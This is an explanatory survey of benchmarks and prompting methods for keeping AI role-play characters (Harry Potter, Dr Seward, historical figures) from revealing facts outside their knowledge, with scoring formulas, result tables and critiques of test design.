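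There appear to be no published TIMECHARA scores for models released in 2025 or 2026, so the figures above reflect the situation in 2024 and are a poor guide to how often a current model would fail. Tests with other designs suggest that the problem persists. Han and colleagues found in 2026 that six models often acknowledged that a question lay outside the character's knowledge and then answered it anyway.

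### Rewarding recall as well as refusal

A character that answers every question with "I don't know what you're talking about" would pass every future question. On the 600 TIMECHARA questions, it would probably also pass the past-absence ones, since it never claims to have been anywhere, and its average would be 50%. That is higher than GPT-3.5 or Mistral scored, even though nobody would want to talk to such a character. A test has to include questions that the character can answer, and it should combine the scores so that success on one kind of question can't make up for failure on the other.

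Tang and colleagues designed their test, KBF-QA, to do this. Its 4,386 multiple-choice questions draw on the researchers' records of which character could know which fact. They cover eight books, two in Chinese and six in English, including *Treasure Island* and *Paradise Lost* (a poem, though the researchers count it among the novels). The character should answer the 2,442 questions whose answers they could know and refuse the other 1,944. Every question offers four possible answers and a fifth option, "I cannot answer this from my own knowledge". A language model drafted the questions, and the researchers checked each one against its scene.

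The two questions to Dr Seward about *Dracula* come from this test. The first is where his patient went after escaping. The options are a ruined churchyard, the quay at Whitby, a deserted house and an empty lodging in Munich, and he should choose the house. The second is whom Lucy was imitating. The true answer, Mina, is among the options, but a model that knows the book still has to choose the refusal.

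The score, knowledge boundary fidelity or KBF, is a harmonic mean of the two accuracies, weighted by the number of questions of each kind:

KBF = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁/a₁ + n₂/a₂)

Here n₁ and a₁ are the number of recall questions and the accuracy on them, and n₂ and a₂ are the same for refusal. If either accuracy is zero, KBF is zero. Tang and colleagues tried, among others, a simple retrieval system that took passages from the whole book without regard to who knew what. It answered 63.8% of the recall questions correctly and refused 10.0% of the questions that it should have refused:

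2,442 / 0.638 ≈ 3,828

1,944 / 0.100 = 19,440

KBF = 4,386 / (3,828 + 19,440) ≈ 0.1885, or 18.9%

The retrieval system's plain share of correct answers would be 40.0%, which doesn't show how badly it does at refusing. A character who refused every question would score higher on that measure, at 44.3%, but would have a KBF of zero. Random guessing among the five options would get 20% of each kind of question right, for a KBF of 20%, slightly above the retrieval system's. The system does worse than chance at refusing because it nearly always picks one of the four substantive answers.

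A low refusal score doesn't show what kind of mistake the model made. On the question about Lucy, one system chose Mr Swales, an answer that is both false and unavailable to Seward. That is probably a guess, but it counts the same as naming Mina, which would be a leak. Guesses and leaks need different remedies, and a builder can tell them apart by recording which option the model chose. Separate scores for each book are also useful, because a quarter of the questions come from one novel, *Ball Lightning*, and only 3% from *Paradise Lost*.

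The multiple-choice format probably makes refusal easier than it is in conversation. The fifth option reminds the model on every question that the character may not know, but a user chatting with Seward gives no such reminder.

### Grading free conversation

When a character talks freely, the grader has to find the leak in whatever it says. For secrets in the context, Zhang solves this by planting the secret. Each scene has a twin that is identical except for the hidden fact, which names an object and a place. If the mechanics say in one version that a mirror is in the warehouse, in the twin they name a different object in a different place. A simple program then searches each reply for 12 objects, 12 places and their synonyms, and the score is

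net use = (share of replies that name the scene's own fact) − (share that name the twin's fact)

The subtraction cancels out lucky guesses. A character who always suggests the basement scores a hit in the version where the basement is the hiding place and a false hit in the other. Human readers agreed with the program on 773 of 782 replies, so this method needs no model judge. Zhang also runs control scenes in which the character can hear and understand the same words, which shows whether a model with a low score is keeping to what the character knows or just saying very little.

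These are among the few results for current models. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of at most 1 percentage point in Zhang's main conditions and used the permitted information in about 99% of the control scenes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the record of the scene listed only the languages the character spoke. So some recent models can avoid using secret information while still using what is permitted. The result does not carry over directly to Harry Potter, because the secrets in these tests were in the context. The model has already learned about Harry's marriage, and in only one version, so a tester can't make a twin of it.

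The layout of the prompt also affected the scores. When Zhang changed only how the scene record was organised, one smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, rose from 0 to 62 points in net use of speech that the character could not hear. Developers should therefore test a character with the exact prompt that the finished product will use.

For facts in the weights, a method from forecasting research looks promising. Researchers often test a model's ability to forecast by having it predict events that have already happened, as if it were writing on an earlier date. The test is worthless if the model remembers the outcome. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check for this by splitting the model's written reasoning into single claims. For each claim c they look for τ(c), the earliest date at which the public could have known it. If the reference date is t, the claim is a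 leak when

τ(c) > t

The method sorts the claims into nine classes to save work. Definitions and stable facts, such as the number of judges on the US Supreme Court, pass without a search. The outcome the model is supposed to predict, and anything that followed from it, fails without a search. Together, these classes cover 30% to 50% of claims. All other claims, including those about events, measurements and published reports, need a date from outside sources. When a claim has only a vague date, the method uses the latest possible one, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.

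One of their examples has a reference date of 1 September 2018 and concerns whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about buying out Tesla. The model's reasoning contained seven claims. Three described events in August and passed. Three more referred to Musk's settlement with the US financial regulator, which the model dated to late August, but a search showed that it happened on 29 September. The last claim gave the size of the fine, which revealed the answer. Four of the seven claims were therefore leaks, and false dates would have let three of them through. A grader should not rely on the model's own dates for when something became known.

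Zhang and colleagues also checked for false alarms by asking three models about events that took place after the models' training had ended, so the models could not have remembered the outcomes. When the models answered without a search tool, the method attributed at most 0.6% of the reasoning behind their forecasts to leaks. To calculate this percentage, the method weights each claim by how much it moved the forecast. A character makes no forecast, so for role-play it is simpler to flag any reply that contains a leaked claim.

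A builder can use the method on a character from a novel by replacing calendar dates with book and chapter numbers, and "the public could have known" with "this character could have known". Suppose Lestrade, at the end of chapter three, says: "I found the word on the wall myself. Mr Holmes will have it that the man was poisoned. But it's the cabman you want, Jefferson Hope." Lestrade found the word and heard Holmes's opinion in chapter three, so the first two claims pass. The third is a leak, because a claim is dated by when the character learns of an event, not when it happens, and Lestrade doesn't learn who committed the murder until chapter seven.

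This would catch the first-year Harry who denies knowing about the car and then mentions Dobby, because the grader dates every claim in the reply, not only those about the event in the question. The method has not been tried for this purpose. Zhang and colleagues tested it on forecasts and leave open-ended writing for future work. Conversation also contains hints that are hard to turn into dated claims. If a user asks a fifteen-year-old Harry whether he is married to Ginny and he answers "Not yet", he has stated only that he is unmarried, which is true and known to him. The grader would pass that reply, although the word "yet" gives away the ending.

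## Testing a historical figure with questions from after their time

Historical figures are easier to test than Harry Potter in one respect, because real events have dates and nobody can know what happened after their own death. Bai and colleagues based their test on this. In their example, a model playing Marilyn Monroe declined to name the 41st president and then named him. They chose 100 people who died between 1890 and 1993, including Oscar Wilde, Marie Curie, Joseph Stalin and Bob Marley, and asked models playing them about presidents of the United States.

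One form of the question identified the president by number, so the model had to work out the date. The other gave a year within 30 years of the historical figure's death, before or after. All four models in the study answered perfectly outside role-play, so missing knowledge can't explain a wrong answer in character.

The test used four models. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are small and free to download, GPT-4.1 nano is the smallest of its family, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a leading model in early 2025. The prompt told the model to play the role and output only the answer, and then named the person. It gave no date and no warning about later events. The models therefore had to infer from the name alone where the person's knowledge ended, and the request for only the answer probably pushed them towards answering.

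### Three measures for one reply

Monroe's reply both refuses and answers, so one score can't describe it. Bai and colleagues use three:

- The *abstention rate* is the share of replies in which the character declines to answer or says that it doesn't know.
- The *answer rate* is the share of replies that name a president, rightly or wrongly.
- *Conditional accuracy* is the share of correct answers among the replies that don't abstain.

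If a character's knowledge ends at death, the abstention rate should be 0% for questions about events before the death and 100% for questions about later events. The answer rate should be the reverse, and conditional accuracy should stay at 100%.

The models came nowhere near this. On questions about the time after the character's death, Llama abstained in 18.7% of its replies and Claude in 9.6%. Yet, as Bai and colleagues report, Llama still named a president in 93.8% of its replies to those questions and Claude in 92.6%. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had to class each reply as refusing, answering or doing both, so the share that did both follows by subtraction:

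Llama: 18.7 + 93.8 − 100 = 12.5%

Claude: 9.6 + 92.6 − 100 = 2.2%

Most of Llama's refusals also gave the answer, as in the reply where Marie Curie asked her husband. Llama withheld the name in only 6.2% of its replies and Claude in 7.4%, so Claude did slightly better by this measure, although its abstention rate was half of Llama's. For a builder who wants to know whether a character reveals later facts, the answer rate is the first measure to check.

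The abstention rate also depends on fine distinctions. Under the judge's instructions, a reply counts as both an abstention and an answer if the character has heard the president's name from a particular person, but only as an answer if the character has simply "heard that it is" that president. The judge agreed with human labels on 96.3% of 162 replies. Another team could reasonably define abstention differently and get a different abstention rate from the same replies, though the answer rate would barely change.

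Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano answered more than 97% of the questions, whether the events came before or after the character's death. That fits the reading in which a character's knowledge extends to the present. But the two models fell short even on that reading, because their conditional accuracy dropped from 100% to about 92%. Llama's dropped by the same amount and Claude's hardly at all. Accuracy also dropped when the models played six living celebrities, including Taylor Swift and Tom Cruise, so the effect doesn't depend on the character being dead.

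### Around the year of death

Bai and colleagues then plotted the abstention and answer rates year by year. A model with a clear but misplaced boundary would change its behaviour abruptly at the wrong date. Instead, Claude's abstention rate rose gradually over the years around the figure's death, while its answer rate fell. Llama's rates changed in the same directions but by less, and those of Gemma and GPT-4.1 nano stayed flat. The researchers concluded that the models had no clear boundary.

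The curves alone don't quite prove this, because each point is an average over all the characters. If a model switched abruptly for every character but dated Monroe's death five years too late and Einstein's three years too early, the averaged curve would still slope gently. To separate the two explanations, Bai and colleagues had to look at what information the models had about each death.

They reasoned that to stop at the right moment, a model must date the event, recall when the character died, and compare the two. The second form of the question supplies the date of the event. To check whether the model knew the death year, they asked for it directly. Llama gave the right year 84% of the time in character and 91% out of character. In character, it therefore named the wrong year for roughly one character in six, which would make the cutoff in the averaged results less sharp even if the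 model always compared the dates correctly.

### What the probes found

To study the comparison itself, the researchers used *probes*. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether the person in the prompt is dead, from the activations alone. If it predicts well for people it wasn't trained on, the activations contain that information in a form that is easy to extract.

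A probe on Llama classified 1,000 dead and 1,000 living people as dead or alive. It was almost always right when the prompt was "Tell me something about" the person, but its accuracy levelled off at about 85% when the prompt was "You are" that person. The drop was smaller for Gemma. When Llama itself was asked whether the person was dead or alive, its answers were always right out of character but only 88.9% right in character.

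Bai and colleagues interpret this as a weaker representation of death during role-play. But counting "alive" as a mistake is odd here, because a Marie Curie who says she is alive is playing the part well. A prompt that puts the model in her place might also be expected to make her seem less dead. The result helps explain why the model doesn't stop at her death, since a living speaker has no obvious last year, but it is weaker evidence that something has gone wrong inside the model.

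A second set of probes tested whether the activations showed if a person was dead or alive in a given year, such as ten years before or after the death. These probes did worse the closer the year was to the death, both in and out of character. Llama's activations seem to show clearly that Monroe was alive in 1940 and dead in 1985, but are less clear about 1961 and 1963. This is consistent with the gradual change in its replies.

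The vagueness extends to dates in general. Another probe predicted a calendar year from the activations, using ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the activations while discouraging large weights:

Ŵ = the W that minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here A is the activations, Y the true years, W the weights, and λ sets how strongly the method penalises large weights. For the release dates of artworks, the years predicted from Llama's activations out of character had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the true years, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Within any single five-year window, the correlation was never above about 0.31. So the activations separate the 1960s from the 1990s quite well but hardly distinguish 1965 from 1968.

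Playing a role made the predicted dates worse. For questions about presidents' terms, the researchers measured the typical error in years:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted year − true year)²)

| Model | Error out of character | Error in character | Rank correlation out of character | Rank correlation in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 years | 10.8 years | 0.996 | 0.974 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 years | 5.4 years | 0.998 | 0.994 |

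The dates moved but the order of events stayed nearly intact, so Bai and colleagues suggest that a role shifts the model's timeline while largely preserving its order. The shift probably differs between characters, because they trained the in-character probe on some characters and tested it on others, and the probe could have learned to correct for a shift common to all characters.

The researchers think this shift causes the loss of accuracy, but they showed only that the two occur together, because they didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed. Their widest test is also hard to interpret. On 100 yes-or-no questions about whether an artwork came out in a certain year, playing a role cut Llama's accuracy from 85.0% to 38.6% and Gemma's from 93.0% to 81.8%. If half the correct answers were "yes", Llama did worse than chance, which confusion about dates would not produce.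 Llama may have been answering "no" for works that appeared after the character's time, and the scoring would count those in-character answers as errors.

### A stricter prompt and what it cost

Since the models were unsure of the death year and didn't reliably compare it with the date of the event, Bai and colleagues wrote a prompt that gave the year of death and told the model to limit the character's knowledge to that year. It also told the model to check the date of each event against the year of death, abstain if the event was later and answer correctly if it was earlier. The table shows the percentages for questions about the time after death. For Claude and GPT-4.1 nano, the figures with this prompt come from adding the reported changes to the original rates.

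| Model | Abstained, plain prompt | Abstained, strict prompt | Answered, plain prompt | Answered, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7 | 68.0 | over 97 | 32.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 98.0 | 92.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | under 3 | about 89 | over 97 | about 23 |

A few added sentences produced this very large improvement and also made the change around the year of death sharper. But the 98% abstention rate overstates Claude's performance, because about one reply in six still gave the president's name, usually after first declining to answer.

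The models also became less accurate on the questions they did answer. Llama's conditional accuracy fell from 92.0% to 85.5% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 83.9%. Claude, which had been almost perfect, lost 7.3 points, and GPT-4.1 nano lost 13.7. A model playing Churchill that correctly declines to answer about Reagan is thus more likely to get the president of 1943 wrong. The researchers think that a stricter role draws the model further into the character's time and distorts its dates more, and results on the artwork probes did get slightly worse under the new prompt. But part of the drop may simply reflect a different mix of questions. Conditional accuracy leaves out abstentions, so under the strict prompt it covers mostly questions from before the character's death, while under the plain prompt it covered both periods.

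The whole study rests mainly on one subject, American presidents, and on models that their makers have since replaced.

### How well models judge when asked directly

Direct tests suggest that models can tell what belongs to which period, despite these failures. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, gave GPT-4.1 statements such as "George Washington joined a Zoom call while president" and had it mark each one possible or not possible. They excluded pairings in which the president served between the technology's invention and its first use in the White House, because those cases are debatable. GPT-4.1 was right 98.2% to 99.8% of the time on batches of six and twenty statements.

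GPT-4.1's mistakes mostly involved presidents who governed close to the time a technology became available. It accepted that John Quincy Adams, who left office in 1829, could have sat for a photograph as president, and that Barack Obama could have used generative AI. It rejected the possibility of photographs of Zachary Taylor and Millard Fillmore, who governed around 1850, when photography was already practical. It also denied that Ulysses Grant had used the White House telephone. This was counted as a mistake but looks correct, because by the researchers' own account the telephone arrived in 1879, two years after he left office.

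Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman tested whether GPT-4.1 could tell if a group of US presidents had all been alive at the same time, and its accuracy fell as the groups grew. In batches of six groups, three of which overlapped, it was right for 95.0% of pairs, 91.0% of groups of three and 85.4% of groups of four. When all six groups in a batch overlapped, it correctly identified only 62.4% of the groups of four. In an earlier version of the test, it first answered that Rutherford Hayes and Dwight Eisenhower couldn't have met, then calculated that both were alive from 1890 to 1893 and called a meeting possible but implausible.

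Models seem to handle dates better when they can reason before answering. In a related task, GPT-4.1 never put a list of 30 or more presidents in exactly the right order, whereas GPT-5 made no mistakes on lists of up to 43 when it could reason at medium or high effort. The researchers didn't test GPT-5 on the anachronism questions, but the result suggests that the prompt in the study of dead characters made the task harder. A model that may output only the answer can't first write down two dates and compare them.

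Models can spot anachronisms in pictures too. *AnachroBench* (2026) tests them on historical scenes edited to include an object from the wrong period. GPT-4o judged 82.3% of the edited pictures correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.8%, counting only pictures whose setting the model had identified.

So a model can often tell that a fact is out of period and still let a character state it. But none of these studies measures both abilities in the same model with the same facts, and GPT-4.1 is much larger than GPT-4.1 nano.

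### Recognising the boundary and keeping to it

CHARM, which Han and colleagues published in September 2026, makes that comparison. It has 40 characters, eight each from the English-speaking world, Spain, China, South Korea and Indonesia. Half are real and half fictional, and each group is split evenly between historical and modern characters. The 20 historical characters, such as Shakespeare, Confucius, King Sejong and Don Quixote, answer the questions. The modern ones, such as Steve Jobs and the footballer Son Heung-min, are mostly subjects of the questions.

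Each item has two stages. The first tests *boundary awareness* with a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you know what a smartphone is?" A model playing Shakespeare should say no. The second tests *boundary compliance* with a concrete question that assumes the character has a smartphone, such as "What do you usually do when your smartphone battery dies?" The model chooses among five options, and the correct one is "I cannot answer that question".

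The questions about time draw on thirty modern concepts. The other questions are about a person from outside the character's world, always a modern figure from the same region. Shakespeare, for instance, has to say whether he knows Beth Harmon, the chess prodigy of the television drama *The Queen's Gambit*, and then who taught her to play. Han and colleagues call these cross-universe questions, but many also involve a gap in time, and in one that pairs Queen Victoria with Steve Jobs, time is the only gap because both were real people.

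A model that says no and then abstains passes both stages. The researchers call it a *compliance gap* when the model says no but then picks a substantive answer, and a *recognition failure* when it says yes and then picks one. A model that says yes and then abstains avoids revealing out-of-character knowledge by luck. The table gives percentages for all six models.

| Model | Aware | Compliance gap | Recognition failure | Abstained |
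|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 94.0 | 33.6 | 2.0 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6 | 24.7 | 15.8 | 59.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.9 | 50.3 | 4.5 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87.8 | 37.4 | 21.5 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 52.0 | 10.5 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3 | 72.1 | 8.9 | 18.9 |

The two kinds of failure together account for every reply that didn't abstain:

GPT-5.5: 100 − 45.2 = 54.8 = 50.3 + 4.5

Gemini 3.5 Flash: 100 − 64.4 = 35.6 = 33.6 + 2.0

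The other rows add up in the same way, apart from a rounding difference of 0.1 for GPT-4o. For GPT-4o, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, about nine in ten failures happened even though the model had recognised the boundary. For Gemma and Qwen, the share was about six in ten. Telling one of the three stronger models what a character could not have known would therefore address only the smaller share of its failures.

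### Modern things and modern people

The overall scores combine two very different results, which the next table separates. The second and third columns give the compliance gap as a percentage. The last two columns cover only the 732 questions about people. They count how often a model denied knowing the person but then chose the true answer, and how many of those cases passed a further check.

| Model | Gap, modern concepts | Gap, people | True answers | Confirmed |
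|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 78.0 | 60 | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 87.8 | 519 | 510 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 55.6 | 388 | 388 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 60.9 | 243 | 212 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.0 | 53.3 | 234 | 189 |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.2 | 30.1 | 101 | 51 |

The two newest models did well on questions about modern concepts. GPT-5.5 had a compliance gap of only 4.5% on these questions, and it would have failed fewer than 15% of them even if all its recognition failures had been about modern concepts. But it did the worst of the six models on questions about people, with a gap of 87.8%.

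Han and colleagues suggest that facts about particular people and characters are harder to suppress than general modern concepts. The wording of the questions may matter just as much. Asking Shakespeare what he does when his smartphone battery dies absurdly assumes that he owns one, and the question has no true answer for the model to reveal. "Who taught Beth Harmon how to play chess?" is an ordinary quiz question with one right answer, and it doesn't mention Shakespeare. A question about the 41st president is of this second type, so GPT-5.5's low score on smartphone questions doesn't show that it would stay in character when asked about presidents.

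The researchers tested whether a model really held the fact by asking for it again with the model playing the other person. In the example, the model plays Beth Harmon and answers "Who taught you how to play chess?" The right answer is Mr Shaibel, the custodian at her orphanage. A case counts as a *parametric override* when the model, as Shakespeare, denies knowing Harmon but still picks Mr Shaibel, then picks him again as Harmon. The repetition makes a lucky guess less likely. The share of true answers that passed was 100% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 98.3% for GPT-5.5, between 78% and 88% for GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma, and 50.5% for Qwen. A further check, which asked each model the original questions without a role, supported the same conclusion.

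Those percentages don't show how few true answers GPT-4o gave. It denied knowing the person in 588 cases but then chose the true answer in only 60 of them. Its gap of 78.0% comes to about 571 cases, so it chose a false option in roughly 510 of them. Confirmed overrides make up about 6% of all 732 questions for GPT-4o and 70% for GPT-5.5. GPT-4o, which had the lowest abstention rate in the whole test, thus revealed the fewest true facts about people from outside the character's world, and GPT-5.5 revealed the most.

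Some of GPT-4o's false choices may be reasonable acting. It had to choose the answer that the character would most likely give, and a Shakespeare who has never heard of Beth Harmon might well guess that an author of chess books taught her. CHARM marks that guess as a failure, as it does the correct answer, Mr Shaibel. Whether a builder should worry about a wrong guess depends on the use, because it could mislead a pupil but can't reveal the plot of *The Queen's Gambit*.

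### Differences between regions

The average compliance gap across the six models was 56.0% for Spanish characters, 48.6% for English-speaking ones, 45.7% for Chinese, 37.9% for Indonesian and 36.5% for Korean. Han and colleagues propose that models contain more information about well-documented characters, which makes that information harder to suppress.

The results for individual models don't support the idea very well. GPT-5.5 had its smallest gap with English-speaking characters, at 38.9%, and a larger one with Korean characters, at 50.4%. Qwen's largest gap was with Korean characters. Each region has only four historical characters and its own set of modern people to ask about, so one unusually easy or difficult pairing can move the average. The researchers call the differences broad tendencies. The results don't give builders of Korean or Indonesian characters good reason to count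 on a lower rate of leaks.

### What the format of the test hides

The correct answer is always "No" in the first stage of CHARM and always to abstain in the second. A model that always gave these answers would score 100% on both stages. An awareness score of 94% could therefore partly reflect a habit of saying no, which CHARM can't detect because it has no questions about things Shakespeare did know. The presidents test controls for this habit because half of its years fall before the character's death.

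A few of the labels are also doubtful. Han and colleagues class Rocky Balboa, the boxer of the *Rocky* films, as historical, which they define as from before 1900. The test marks a model wrong if it plays him as knowing what a smartphone is, although the first film came out in 1976 and later ones show him in the 2010s. He is one of 20 characters, so this label affects at most 5% of the questions about modern concepts.

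Like Tang and colleagues' questions, CHARM is probably easier than conversation because it lists abstaining as an answer option. In a chat, a model playing Shakespeare could also ask what a smartphone is or misunderstand the word, but CHARM has no option for either. Han and colleagues plan a version with open conversation.

The two stages took place in separate conversations, so "recognised but answered anyway" describes a model's responses across both. In one conversation, GPT-4o said that Shakespeare had never heard of Beth Harmon. In the other, where nobody had asked whether he knew her, it chose an answer to a question about who her teacher was. To measure the effect of this separation, the researchers gave GPT-4o both questions about people in a single conversation, with the yes-or-no question first. It abstained on 590 of the 732 concrete questions (80.6%), compared with 76 (10.4%)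 when the conversations were separate.

Han and colleagues warn that GPT-4o may have just been staying consistent with the "No" it had given, so they don't take the improvement as proof that it applied the boundary. The distinction matters less to a builder, since the character withholds the answer either way. The check covered only one older model and questions about people, but it suggests that a model is much more likely to use its knowledge of the boundary if the context mentions the boundary first.

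## Instructing the model to keep to the character's knowledge

Changing the instructions is the easiest way to keep a character within its knowledge. It takes effect at once and works even with commercial models whose weights a builder can't alter. A few sentences had a large effect in the strict prompt for dead historical figures, but that prompt could give a year of death, and every question concerned a president whose dates are well known. A prompt for Harry Potter can specify only that he is at the end of his first year, so the model has to infer whether an event comes before or after that.

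### The plain instruction and three additions to it

Ahn and colleagues gave every model a basic prompt that set the character's point in time, forbade any mention of later facts, and asked for the character's tone, manner and vocabulary. With this prompt, GPT-4 Turbo passed 46.5% of the questions about future events.

The researchers then tried three common ways of improving a model's answers:

- *Step-by-step reasoning* adds "Let's think step by step" after the question. GPT-4 Turbo passed 48.5%.
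- *Worked examples* place four sample questions with good answers before the real question. It passed 47.0%.
- *Self-correction* has the model grade its own reply and rewrite it, up to three times. It passed 48.0%.

Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so none of these results is clearly better than the plain instruction. The additions did help a little with questions about the past. With worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo passed 57% of the questions with a false premise, up from 44%.

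The grading scheme may explain why self-correction did so little to reduce leaks about the future. The model gives its reply three points if it fits the character's knowledge and none if it doesn't, adds one to three points for personality, and stops rewriting once the total reaches five. If the model doesn't notice that an event lies in the future when it writes the reply, it will probably miss this again when grading. The reply then gets all three points for knowledge despite the leak, and a passable imitation of Harry's manner is enough to bring the total to five.

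### Dating the event in a separate step

A method called Narrative-Experts worked much better. Ahn and colleagues designed it to make the model settle when an event happened, and who was there, before anyone speaks in character. The "experts" are the same model with different prompts:

1. The first call shows the model the question and asks which scene it refers to. The model describes the scene and names its book and chapter.
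2. An ordinary program compares that chapter with the character's moment. If the scene comes later, the program writes a hint that the question concerns the character's future and that the model must not answer it or mention later facts. It then skips to step 4.
3. If the scene is in the past, a second call asks the model to list everyone who was there. If the character is missing from the list, the program writes a hint that the character was absent and must not imply otherwise.
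4. The final call contains the plain instruction, the question and any hint, and the model replies as the character.

Suppose an interviewer asks Harry, at the end of his first year (book 1, chapter 17), about the flight to school in the enchanted car. The first call should place the flight in book 2, chapter 5. That is later than Harry's point in the story, so the program adds the hint about the future, and Harry should reply that he doesn't know what the interviewer means. If the interviewer asks Hermione at Halloween of her second year (book 2, chapter 8), the flight is in the past. The second call should list Harry and Ron as present but not Hermione, so the program adds the hint about absence. Ron, asked at the same point, gets no hint and describes the flight from memory.

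The table shows the percentage of replies that passed, first with the plain instruction and then with Narrative-Experts. All the results are from 2024.

| Model | Future | Past-absence | Past-presence | Past-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0 → 94.5 | 74.0 → 84.0 | 90.0 → 83.0 | 65.5 → 68.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 → 92.5 | 75.0 → 90.0 | 90.0 → 90.0 | 59.0 → 67.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29.0 → 47.5 | 33.0 → 70.0 | 91.0 → 86.0 | 41.5 → 43.5 |
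| Mistral 7B | 44.5 → 55.0 | 53.0 → 81.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 38.0 → 42.5 |

GPT-4o's failure rate on the future questions fell from more than half to about one in eighteen. On a sample of 50 questions, human readers passed an average of 40 of GPT-4 Turbo's replies with the method, compared with 31.5 without it.

The smaller models gained less on future questions, each for a different reason. Mistral classified only 30.5% of future events as future, which is worse than chance, so it seldom received the hint it needed. GPT-3.5 classified 75.5% of them correctly but passed only 47.5% of the questions, so it failed at least 28% of the questions despite having the right hint. Anyone who uses this method should record the hints as well as the replies, because a wrong hint and an ignored hint need different fixes.

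Wrong hints also explain why some characters got worse at describing events they had attended. If the first call wrongly places the car flight in the third book, the program instructs the model playing Ron to deny something Ron did. GPT-4 Turbo placed 5.5% of past events in the future and marked 2% of attending characters as absent. There are no such figures for GPT-4o, whose score on attended events fell from 90.0% to 83.0%. With only 100 questions, that drop could be chance, but the scores of GPT-3.5 and Mistral fell by similar amounts.

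The method is also slower and more expensive. A question about the future takes two calls instead of one, and a question about the past takes three. In each check, the model also has to write out its reasoning before the character can answer. A builder could save time by running both checks at once, but the second check would sometimes be unnecessary.

Narrative-Experts has gaps that the test doesn't reveal. It dates the event in the question, so it helps little when a user says "Tell me about your family", and Harry could still bring up his wife. It also does little to protect secrets. Tang and colleagues asked Dr Seward whom Lucy was imitating in her diary, in a past entry that she wrote while he was absent. The hint would be not to imply that he was there, but he could still name Mina. To prevent that, a builder would need another check on whether anyone had told him.

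The wording of the hint also matters. If the hint places an event in Harry's future, the model may have him say "That hasn't happened yet". It would be safer to write that Harry has never heard of the event and should sound puzzled.

### Telling the model that its memory ends on a date

For a historical figure, the builder can use a *prompted cutoff*, an instruction to answer as if the model knew nothing after a stated date. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two such prompts on DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. One tells the model that its memory ends on 31 December of a certain year. The model must assume that it never learned any later facts, even ones that seem obvious, and give only the answer.

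The researchers wrote three sets of questions and counted an answer as a success when the cutoff moved it towards what was known earlier. The table shows the average over the three models and both prompts.

| Subject | Example | Answer under the cutoff | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that changed | Who is the US president? (2022) | Joe Biden | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean? (about 2010) | The ticking of a clock | 70.0% |
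| Consequences of later events | In what year are the Tokyo Olympics held? (2018) | 2020 | 19.2% |

The Olympics question is harder because it doesn't mention the pandemic, which delayed the Games from 2020 to 2021. The model may have learned "2021" as the year of the Tokyo Games, with nothing to mark it as the result of an event in 2020. To answer as someone in 2018 would have, it has to connect that date to the pandemic, set the pandemic aside and work out what people then expected. Gao and colleagues suggest that missing dates in the training text may contribute to such failures.

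Users often ask historical characters about their plans. A Londoner in June 1914 who is asked about his walking holiday in Belgium that September should be looking forward to it. If the model makes him worry about getting home, it has used its knowledge of the coming war without mentioning it.

### Recalling the limit before answering

In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) got the model to keep to the cutoff better by having it write one or two short sentences before its answer. With their *Self-Recall* prompt, the model writes a sentence stating its own limit, for example that it knows only what was public by the end of 2004. With *Question-Recall*, it writes a sentence giving any events relevant to the question, with their years, or saying that there were none before the cutoff. The two prompts can be combined.

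The researchers tested these prompts on the question sets Gao and colleagues wrote. The table gives the percentage of questions about consequences for which the model chose the correct answer under the cutoff.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff only | 50.5 | 39.0 | 61.6 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 25.1 | 32.6 | 61.2 |
| With a plan, then reasoning | 31.7 | 36.4 | 56.4 |
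| With Self-Recall | 64.6 | 53.2 | 68.4 |
| With Question-Recall | 55.1 | 43.6 | 68.9 |
| With both, Self-Recall first | 66.4 | 58.6 | 70.2 |

Most of GPT-4o's improvement came from Self-Recall, which adds only one sentence to each reply. A builder with little time should try that first.

These percentages can be used to compare prompts within the study, but they are a poor guide to how often a cutoff will fail elsewhere. With the same basic prompt and similar scoring, GPT-4o succeeded on 14.4% of the questions about consequences in the earlier study and 56.7% in this one. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models could answer correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

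They also tested whether the time between the cutoff and the event matters. The test uses 900 events, mostly wars and battles, with 100 from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. For each one, the model has to say whether an event of that name has ever occurred. The cutoff year ranges from the year of the event to nine years earlier, so the correct answer is always "No". The researchers included only events that the model could date correctly without a cutoff.

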